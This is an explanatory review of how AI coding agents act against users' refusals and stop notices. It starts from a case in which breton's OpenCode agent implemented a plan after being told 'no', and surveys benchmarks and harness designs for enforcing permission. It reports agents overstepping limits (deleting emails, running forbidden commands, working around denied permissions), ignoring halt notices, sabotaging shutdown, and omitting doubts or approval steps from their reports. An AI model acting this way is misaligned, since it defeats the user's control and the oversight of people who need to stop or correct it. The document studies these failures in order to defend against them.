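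Agents that opened the second record rarely acted afterwards, while about three quarters of the others acted. The newest models always opened it, but their caution depended on a sign that the record existed, as the second row shows. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if two situations look the same to an agent, it can't act less often in one than in the other before it asks its first question. OpenCode's fixed notice to breton's agent had the same weakness.

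The instruction to do only what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. It made agents more reluctant in general, but didn't help them detect a problem they had no evidence of. When the search hid the second match, each agent given the instruction still acted almost as often with two matches as with one.

Users' statements also affected whether agents went ahead. In another set of tasks, the record showed that a folder or account wasn't empty. Agents that normally acted reliably went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about it, but in only 28% when the user wrongly said it was empty. The statement seems to have prompted them to check. But when a user wrongly said that there was only one matching reservation, the share of runs in which agents went ahead rose from 65% to 78%. A user's statement can therefore make an agent more or less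 careful, depending on whether the agent checks it against the record.

Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action. Agents that had held back became more willing to act, but most didn't mention the doubt in at least half of the runs in which they acted, leaving the user without the information needed to decide whether to undo the action.

### How often agents go beyond their instructions

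Several benchmarks estimate how often agents exceed their authority across a wider range of work. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases. In its opening example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived and deleted some of them. No important message is lost, but she had asked only for suggestions.

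They ran four current models on every task, in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across individual combinations. The overall rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that one model opened the second record far more often when it reasoned longer. More reasoning may help more when there is a fact to look up than when the agent has to recognise the limits of its permission.

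*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless requests that gave them opportunities to do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Across about 7,500 runs, the agents overreached roughly 11% of the time on average. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark that searches for scenarios likely to provoke overreach, reports a rate of 19.5%.

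The researchers built their tasks around known failures or deliberate temptations, so these figures don't estimate how often agents take unauthorised actions in ordinary use. They also decided in advance which actions would count, so an agent could have overstepped in ways they didn't score.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, report a much higher figure, 80.8%, but they measured something different. They gave nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, 90 tasks with a hidden danger, a missing detail or an impossible goal. In 80.8% of cases, the model at least intended to go ahead anyway. It completed the undesirable action in 41.3%.

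One pattern they describe is "request-primacy", in which a model recognises a problem and then dismisses it because the user asked. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, noted that a 20,000 GB storage partition couldn't fit on a 54 GB disk, then tried to create it "as requested". This resembles an extreme form of the action view, since the model lets the initial request outweigh everything it learns later. But this user had requested the partition and never withdrew the request, whereas breton had requested only a plan and refused the next step.

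Some agents recognise a problem with a task only after acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was sound and the other contained a flaw that should have made the agent stop or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Told to cancel a flight and rebook, some agents cancelled first, then found no suitable replacement and reported that they couldn't finish. The flaws were in the instructions, tools or records, so the agents had to find their own reason to stop, which is harder than accepting one from the user.

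METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for risks, keeps a list of more deliberate cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. METR chose the 18 cases that seemed most interesting from its own evaluations, added all 24 public cases it found that were described in enough detail, and included 2 that companies reported anonymously. The list therefore shows what can happen, but not how often it does. breton's agent fits the list poorly, because its reasoning suggests that it misread the user's wish and gives no sign that it knowingly defied the user.

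### When the user has ruled something out

When an agent acts against a user's explicit words, the situation is closer to breton's case. This was the most common complaint in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Agents had violated a stated constraint in 38.3% of the episodes, and in 49.5% of those from command-line tools such as OpenCode. Some agents marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required, even after repeated objections. Others ran destructive commands that nobody had authorised.

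Developers also complained that agents kept asking for confirmation after being told not to, so there is some basis in real sessions for suspecting that a user might resent a question. But those developers had explicitly told the agents not to ask, which breton hadn't done.

In about 90% of all 16,118 episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Just 11 episodes caused harm that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent crossed an explicit boundary, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

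Two experts read 200 of the episodes and confirmed 93% as genuine. However, the category of constraint violations is broad enough to include both writing too much code when a developer asked for minimal code and running a command the developer had forbidden. Tang and colleagues also don't count direct answers to an agent's question separately.

A refusal given in advance can also work well. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) includes tasks where an agent must cancel a subscription while the company offers a discount or a pause instead. The models didn't treat the instruction to cancel as a refusal of those offers, so the company's tactics worked unless the user added a sentence refusing them. Refusing the offers helped the agent finish its task, whereas breton's refusal left the agent with no task to finish, which may be a harder instruction to follow.

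In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated user spoke only when the agent contacted it, and refused if the agent proposed an unauthorised action. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task took an unauthorised action in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

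Asking is therefore associated with better behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the answers caused it, since a model inclined to ask may be more careful anyway. The 14.0% also includes both agents that went ahead after a refusal and agents that had asked about something else, so it isn't a rate of ignored refusals.

### When someone tells a running agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests most directly whether an agent stops when told to. The agent had to check a server's health by running several harmless commands and then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. In half of the runs, the notice came from the server, at the end of a command's output. In the other half, Munirathinam inserted the same text as a message in the conversation.

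GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of the 40 runs. After the halt notice, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. In the 20 runs where it was in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but carried on, typically finishing the work first and mentioning the halt afterwards.

When Munirathinam repeated the server version, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. In a further test on a simulated task, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent of the six, each stopped in at most 5 of 20.

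Munirathinam also tried a notice prohibiting automated access, which appeared when the agent logged in, before it had started work. The table compares the two situations for the models tested in both.

| Model | Withdrew when the notice came at login | Stopped when the notice came midway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

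The two OpenAI models were much worse at stopping halfway than at not starting. The agent had not yet changed any code when breton said "no", so the timing was closer to that of the notice at login. But the agent had already spent part of the session preparing the plan, and may have treated implementation as the next step of a job in progress.

These notices were technical messages addressed to any automated agent, not refusals from the user, so a model might reasonably doubt whether they override the person who gave it the task. If the user had typed "no", it would have been clear who was refusing. In a smaller test of the login notice, GPT-4o usually went ahead once its instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check. Most of the models are also old, and every command was harmless, so finishing the job did no damage.

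Munirathinam discusses two other lines of work that test situations closer to a user changing their mind. In InterruptBench, by Zou and colleagues (2026), users add to, revise or retract a request while an agent is navigating the web, and this remains difficult for strong models. Schlatter and colleagues (2025) warned models mid-task that their environment was about to shut down. Even with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, some models sabotaged it to finish the task, in up to 97% of runs.

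Together these results make it plausible that an agent would go ahead after a "no", and they show that an agent can notice an instruction to stop without obeying it. They don't measure how often an agent asks a yes/no question, the user declines, and the agent acts anyway, as happened to breton.

### Why agents overreach

One proposed cause is training that rewards agents for finishing tasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers can easily reward code that passes its tests but find it harder to measure whether an agent kept to a user's constraints. In their data, the share of complaints about faulty code fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share about violated constraints rose. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot has reported "excessive proactiveness" in its Kimi K3 model and suspects that training on long tasks caused it.

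The explanation fits the models that noticed a halt and finished anyway, but the evidence for it is indirect. The overall rate of complaints per message fell over the same period, so violated constraints could make up a growing share of complaints without becoming more frequent. The share of complaints about doing too much also fell, though one would expect it to rise if training were making agents steadily more overeager. Skill at finishing tasks doesn't seem to be the problem in itself, since Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how often an agent completed its tasks and how often it exceeded its authority. A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in this part of their training, and none of these studies does that.

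The evidence is stronger for a second cause, the instructions and software around the model (the harness), because researchers can change these while keeping the model the same. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several harnesses. It overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, where it tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code with permission checks turned off. Despite their caution, agents in OpenHands completed slightly more of their tasks.

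Wording had an effect too. When Qu and colleagues removed a passage that spelled out what the user had consented to, Sonnet 4.6's rate in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8% on 76 scenarios. GLM-4.6's rate rose from zero to 17.1%, but by only 2.6 points on a broader set of scenarios in which other features also varied. Shayegani and colleagues cut Claude Opus 4's rate of blindly pursuing a goal from 63% to 21% by telling it to pause and reflect before each step.

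The size of the harness effect is uncertain. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, three harnesses, including OpenHands and one built on Anthropic's software, all averaged between 18% and 20%. A harness also combines a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages), a set of tools, and rules for when to pause, so a difference between two harnesses doesn't show which of these caused it. breton's session used OpenCode, which neither group tested.

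Mixed signals are the third candidate, which efitz and nubg favoured in the Hacker News thread. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 87 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, an ordinary pressure, such as a setting, an old note or a message from someone else, pushed the agent towards an unauthorised action. In the other, an attacker had planted malicious instructions. Agents took the unauthorised action in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions. This shows that harmless-looking context can mislead an agent, but not how much, because the study had no version without pressure for comparison.

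Models can follow clear rules, at least in short, artificial cases. Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined when to act and when to ask, and the models chose correctly at least 97% of the time. That suggests many failures come from uncertainty about what the user has delegated. In the real sessions, however, Tang and colleagues attributed 36.5% of the episodes to an agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 15.4% to an unclear or inconsistent instruction. They couldn't determine the cause of another 26.9%, and the model that assigned the causes agreed with human experts in only 72% of the cases checked.

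Mixed signals can explain only part of what breton's agent did, because it had already reinterpreted the "no" before it considered the notice about build mode. Researchers could measure the notice's effect by replaying the session many times with and without it, and with "yes", "no" and an unrelated question as the user's reply. If the agent implemented the plan after "no" only when the notice was present, the problem would lie mainly in the harness. If it did so equally often without the notice, the problem would lie mainly in how the model interprets refusals.

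## Should the model interpret a refusal, or should the software enforce it?

A developer who wants agents to respect refusals can train the model to interpret "no" correctly, or build the harness to block the refused action whatever the model concludes. In breton's session, the "no" reached the model as ordinary text and OpenCode would run any edit the model requested, so whether the refusal was respected depended on the model's interpretation.

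### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Both companies want their models to look beyond literal wording, which might seem to encourage the kind of reinterpretation that breton's model made.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, but should remain faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users direct the model's work within limits that OpenAI and developers set.

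The new text also restricts what a model may do based on a guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's choice as "a decision the user has already made". The same passage warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, as breton's model did when it took "no" to mean "just do it".

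KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, picks out several rules about context:

- A preference the model has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.
- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it has concluded.
- It should not use context merely because the context is available.
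- If something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, it should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically, for example, should ask first if the bank details on a bill have changed.

Under these rules, a user who asks for a plan and then declines it has explicitly refused its implementation. That refusal overrides any wish the agent infers from the original call. Mowshowitz also points out a new rule against getting around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so an agent that has been refused couldn't pass the edit to a second agent.

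Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and uses it to train Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two give much the same guidance on refusals. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised, and to respect a decision even after flagging it as a mistake. It also warns Claude to be especially careful before concluding that an instruction or boundary doesn't apply.

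The constitution gives the action view some support. Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time during a long task, and encourages Claude to keep working productively in the meantime. That is a reason to do other work while a question is open, but not to go ahead after a "no", which settles the question.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Claude misread breton's answer seven weeks after Anthropic published its constitution. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, but a bare "no" to a yes/no question should have been an obvious case too.

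### How software represents permission

A harness can keep a record of what the user has allowed, separate from the conversation. Plan and build modes are the crudest form, because one setting covers every edit in the session. Many harnesses also pause before individual actions, such as running a command or changing a file, until the user approves or denies them. Some let the user approve similar actions for the rest of the session.

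In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model makes many of these decisions by sorting proposed actions into acceptable and unacceptable. The user has fewer prompts to answer, but the check on one model now depends on another model's judgement.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, handles questions more carefully. When a tool asks the user for information through MCP, the reply is labeled "accept" if the user submitted an answer, "decline" if they explicitly refused, or "cancel" if they dismissed the question without choosing.

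| Mechanism | What the software records | Does it keep "no" apart from a missing answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and build modes | The current mode | No. A typed "no" and silence both leave the mode as it was |
| Prompt about one action | Approval or denial of that action | Yes, provided the prompt waits for an answer |
| Auto mode | The classifier's verdict | No. For actions the classifier decides, nobody asks the user |
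| MCP question | "Accept", "decline" or "cancel" | Yes. Refusing and dismissing the question have different labels |

The difference between "decline" and "cancel" affects what the agent should do next. A user who closed the dialog by accident may be glad to be asked again, while one who declined may be irritated. Neither user has agreed to anything, but the labels only record the user's choice, so a badly written tool could still go ahead after receiving "decline".

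### When the harness loses the answer

Software can also misreport a refusal to the model. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported that after they rejected the agent's request to switch modes, Cursor sent the model a notice that the mode had changed. If so, Cursor's fault was worse than OpenCode's. OpenCode's notice was true but irrelevant to breton's answer, whereas Cursor's would have indicated that the user had accepted the switch they rejected. Training the model to interpret refusals better wouldn't help much in this case, since it would have false information about what had happened.

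Claude Code reportedly had a different problem with its question dialog for a time in 2026. If the user left a question unanswered for 60 seconds, the harness sent the model an instruction to proceed. From version 2.1.200, the dialog waited for an answer by default.

A time limit of this kind suits someone who leaves an agent running overnight and doesn't want it to stall on a question about file names, but it is a poor way to obtain permission. A user reading a long plan may not finish it within a minute. A user who has stepped away doesn't meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, because they don't know there is a question to answer.

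Unlike breton, some users don't answer. If the harness turns a missing answer into "proceed", the model gets the same message whether the user is content, undecided or out of the room. Designers who want unattended work to continue can let the user set a time limit in advance, and let the agent work on tasks that don't depend on the answer.

### The case for blocking changes in the harness

In the Hacker News thread, verdverm proposed that the harness should ask for confirmation at the tool call. A fuller version of the proposal would also have the harness remember the answer:

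1. The agent submits its question through the harness, attached to the plan it concerns.
2. The user declines, and the harness stores the refusal as a setting.
3. The harness rejects any tool call that would carry out the plan.
4. The model learns that the user has declined, so that it can reply sensibly.
5. Only the user can lift the block.

With this design, breton's model could still have interpreted "no" as "just do it", but its edits would have failed. The protection doesn't depend on how well the model understands English or whether it prioritizes finishing over obeying. It would also restrain models like those in Munirathinam's tests that acknowledged a notice to stop and then finished the job, and it fits Carey's argument for a separate shutdown component.

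Another reason for the harness to block edits is that the user can release a wrongly blocked edit by pressing a button, which is far less trouble than undoing an unwanted edit.

OpenCode had no way to know that a question was pending, or that the next message answered it, because breton's agent asked in ordinary prose. A harness could require agents to use a dialog for such questions, but a model might still ask in prose. A safer default is to block all edits after the agent presents a plan until the user approves it through the interface, so that a refusal typed as text can't release them.

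Cline works roughly this way when users approve a plan by switching modes. The switch can count as approval only if the harness verifies that the user made it. A mode that changes by itself, or stays on from an earlier task, doesn't show that the user approved the plan.

### Answering with more than yes or no

Users often want to give an answer like "No, use the existing database", but a two-button dialog doesn't let them. wongarsu made a similar point about planning in coding agents.

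This is a good reason to put a text box next to the buttons, but it doesn't require the harness to pass the refusal to the model only as text. The user can press "decline" and type an explanation. The software then enforces the refusal, and the model interprets the explanation. The harness can block the plan without determining whether the user meant "not at all", "not yet" or "not this version".

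The remaining possible meaning of "no" is "don't ask me", which needs a separate control. A user who is tired of questions can turn them off in the settings, where the choice is deliberate and the user can see what it covers. Then nobody has to infer standing permission from a "no".

### What an agent may do and what the user asked for

Working out which actions a refusal covers is much harder for software. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people who build software handle this. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more to see whether the same patterns appeared in a larger group. The 107 respondents who didn't rule out having seen an agent ask for permission also answered questions about such requests.

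Practitioners judged an agent's requests by both their fit with the task and their risk. About two thirds (67.3%) were less likely to grant a request that didn't match what they had asked for. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights.

The interviewees didn't see permission to work somewhere as a request to change everything there. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and altered the project's README, the introductory page for its users. Neither agent necessarily broke a rule in the software. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

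One interviewee was using OpenAI's Codex agent in a mode that should have asked for permission, and refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee said it "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do."

The agent may have done nothing wrong. A user who won't let it read a file may still want it to find a way to finish the task without that file. Salerno and colleagues contrast "you are not allowed to read my passwords file" with a ban on anything that requires the password. The interviewee couldn't tell which boundary the agent had respected, and most approval prompts don't let users specify which one they mean.

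A harness could offer both choices, perhaps as "Not this command" and "Don't make this change at all". It can enforce the first exactly. To enforce the second, it would have to recognise every other way to make the same change, and shell commands can rewrite a file in countless ways. A classifier could judge whether each later action falls under the refusal. That would again leave a model to interpret the refusal, but this model would have no task of its own to finish.

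The simplest alternative is to make the session read-only after a refusal until the user asks for something else. This blocks too much, because a user who turns down a search page may still want an unrelated bug fix. Having to release the block when requesting the fix would be a minor inconvenience after a refused plan, but would soon become tiresome after every denied command. A sensible harness would therefore use the broad block for plans and the narrow one for single actions.

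The study relies on what volunteers remembered and chose to report, so it can't show how often agents work around denials. Only one interviewee described such a case, and Salerno and colleagues dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour because its fixed answers were too restrictive.

### If people approve everything

Permission prompts protect users only if users read them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and about a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts.

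A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. But Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that also suggests carelessness. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions under different systems, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review the actions.

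This is a serious objection to asking more questions, but a weak one to enforcing an answer the user has already given. Once breton had said "no", blocking the edits would have required no further prompt. The objection does affect where a harness should ask. One question about a whole plan takes less attention than thirty about its individual edits, and people are more likely to read it.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user can undo an action, so that warnings stand out when the consequences are permanent. They also describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. Without intermediate confirmation, one early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

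Fatigue also makes past approvals weaker evidence of what a user wants. An agent that has seen a user approve a hundred requests might conclude that the user wants it to proceed, when the user was only clicking through prompts to meet a deadline. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating such approvals as stable preferences. A refusal is better evidence, because someone clicking out of habit presses "allow", so a user who says "no" has probably paid attention to the question.

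### Keeping a record of what the user approved

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps permissions outside the model and updates them as the user's instructions change. For each task, the system builds a graph of linked entries. Some entries hold what the user has authorised, some hold facts from a trusted source such as an airline's database, and others hold what follows from those authorisations and facts.

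Suppose a user sets a $100 limit for a flight, and the current fare is $80. The proposed payment depends on both the limit and the fare, and the system authorises it. If the fare rises to $120, the system recalculates the payment and no longer authorises it, so the agent can't pay until the user raises the limit. If the user has also approved a ticket for a second passenger, that approval remains in force because it doesn't depend on the fare that changed.

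The system gives every consequence an authority of 1 or 0. An out-of-date entry always gets 0. For a current one, the answer depends on which of three rules the developer has assigned to it:

- **Inherit:** the entry adds no new consequence, so it has authority if every permission it relies on does.
- **Bounded:** it must also fall within a limit the user has set, such as the $100.
- **Confirm:** the user must have approved this particular consequence in its current version.

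Facts always have an authority of 0, because learning that something is true doesn't give anyone permission. OpenCode's notice about build mode would be a fact in this sense, so it couldn't authorise an edit.

Before an action runs, the system checks everything the action depends on. It then permits the action, blocks it because a business rule forbids it, or requests any missing information that it can't derive from another answer. Wang and colleagues prove that this produces the smallest set of requests that covers the gaps in the current check, though not necessarily the shortest conversation.

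Supplying information never counts as approval. If an agent needs a reason for cancelling a flight, the system asks the user for one and explains that the answer won't authorise the cancellation. It then displays the exact action, with any charge or refund, and the user must type CONFIRM. Any other reply goes back to the conversation without authorising anything. Each confirmation lets the agent take only the displayed action, and only once, so if the agent changes the booking, it has to ask again.

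Under these rules, breton's "no" couldn't have released an edit, however the model interpreted it. A "yes, go ahead" couldn't have released one either, which is a drawback of such strict rules. The rules also wouldn't stop the agent from raising the same proposal again in conversation, so the model would still need some tact.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in which a language model played the customer. The table compares agents that had only the company's policy in their instructions with agents that also had the graph. A safe success is a task completed without any unsafe actions, which are actions that broke the policy or lacked adequate authorisation.

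| Tasks and model | Safe successes, policy only | Safe successes, with graph | Tasks with an unsafe action, policy only | Tasks with an unsafe action, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 80.0% | 8 | 0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.6-Terra | 50.0% | 64.0% | 18 | 4 |
| Airline, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 50.0% | 72.0% | 23 | 2 |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | 85.1% | 3 | 1 |
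| Retail, GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 69.3% | 15 | 1 |
| Retail, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 78.1% | 82.5% | 8 | 0 |

Across all 492 runs, the number with an unsafe action fell from 75 to 8. Overall task success stayed level or rose in five of the six settings, so the drop didn't come from agents refusing to act.

Much of the improvement came from simply checking actions. On the airline tasks, checks alone cut the unsafe runs from 49 to 19 out of 150. Requesting missing information and approvals in a structured way brought the number down to 14, and keeping the record from one action to the next reduced it to 6. When Wang and colleagues stopped requiring separate approval for consequences, the number rose to 18. In one example, a customer who pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate loses the remaining $152, and approving the payment doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to that loss.

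A second test used 936 constructed cases in which permissions or facts changed before the agent could act. A system that relied on old approvals acted unsafely in 702 of them. A system that discarded every approval and started again never acted unsafely, but with only four answers available from the user, it reached the right outcome in 25% of cases. The graph reached it in 91.7%, also without an unsafe action. In 117 cases the user refused to approve a consequence, which comes closest to breton's situation. But these refusals were supplied as ready-made entries, with no language model involved, so the test couldn't show whether a system would recognise a refusal in conversation.

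The evidence is also limited because Wang and colleagues ran each customer-service task only once per model and method, and relied on two copies of GPT-5.6-Sol to judge whether actions were safe, with a human settling disagreements. The system also depends on developers to write out what each tool does, what it affects and which consequences need approval. That is feasible for an airline, whose agents use a short list of tools to book, change and cancel. A coding agent with shell access has no such list. Its developers could fairly easily specify actions such as "edit this file" or "publish this release", but not everything a shell command might do.
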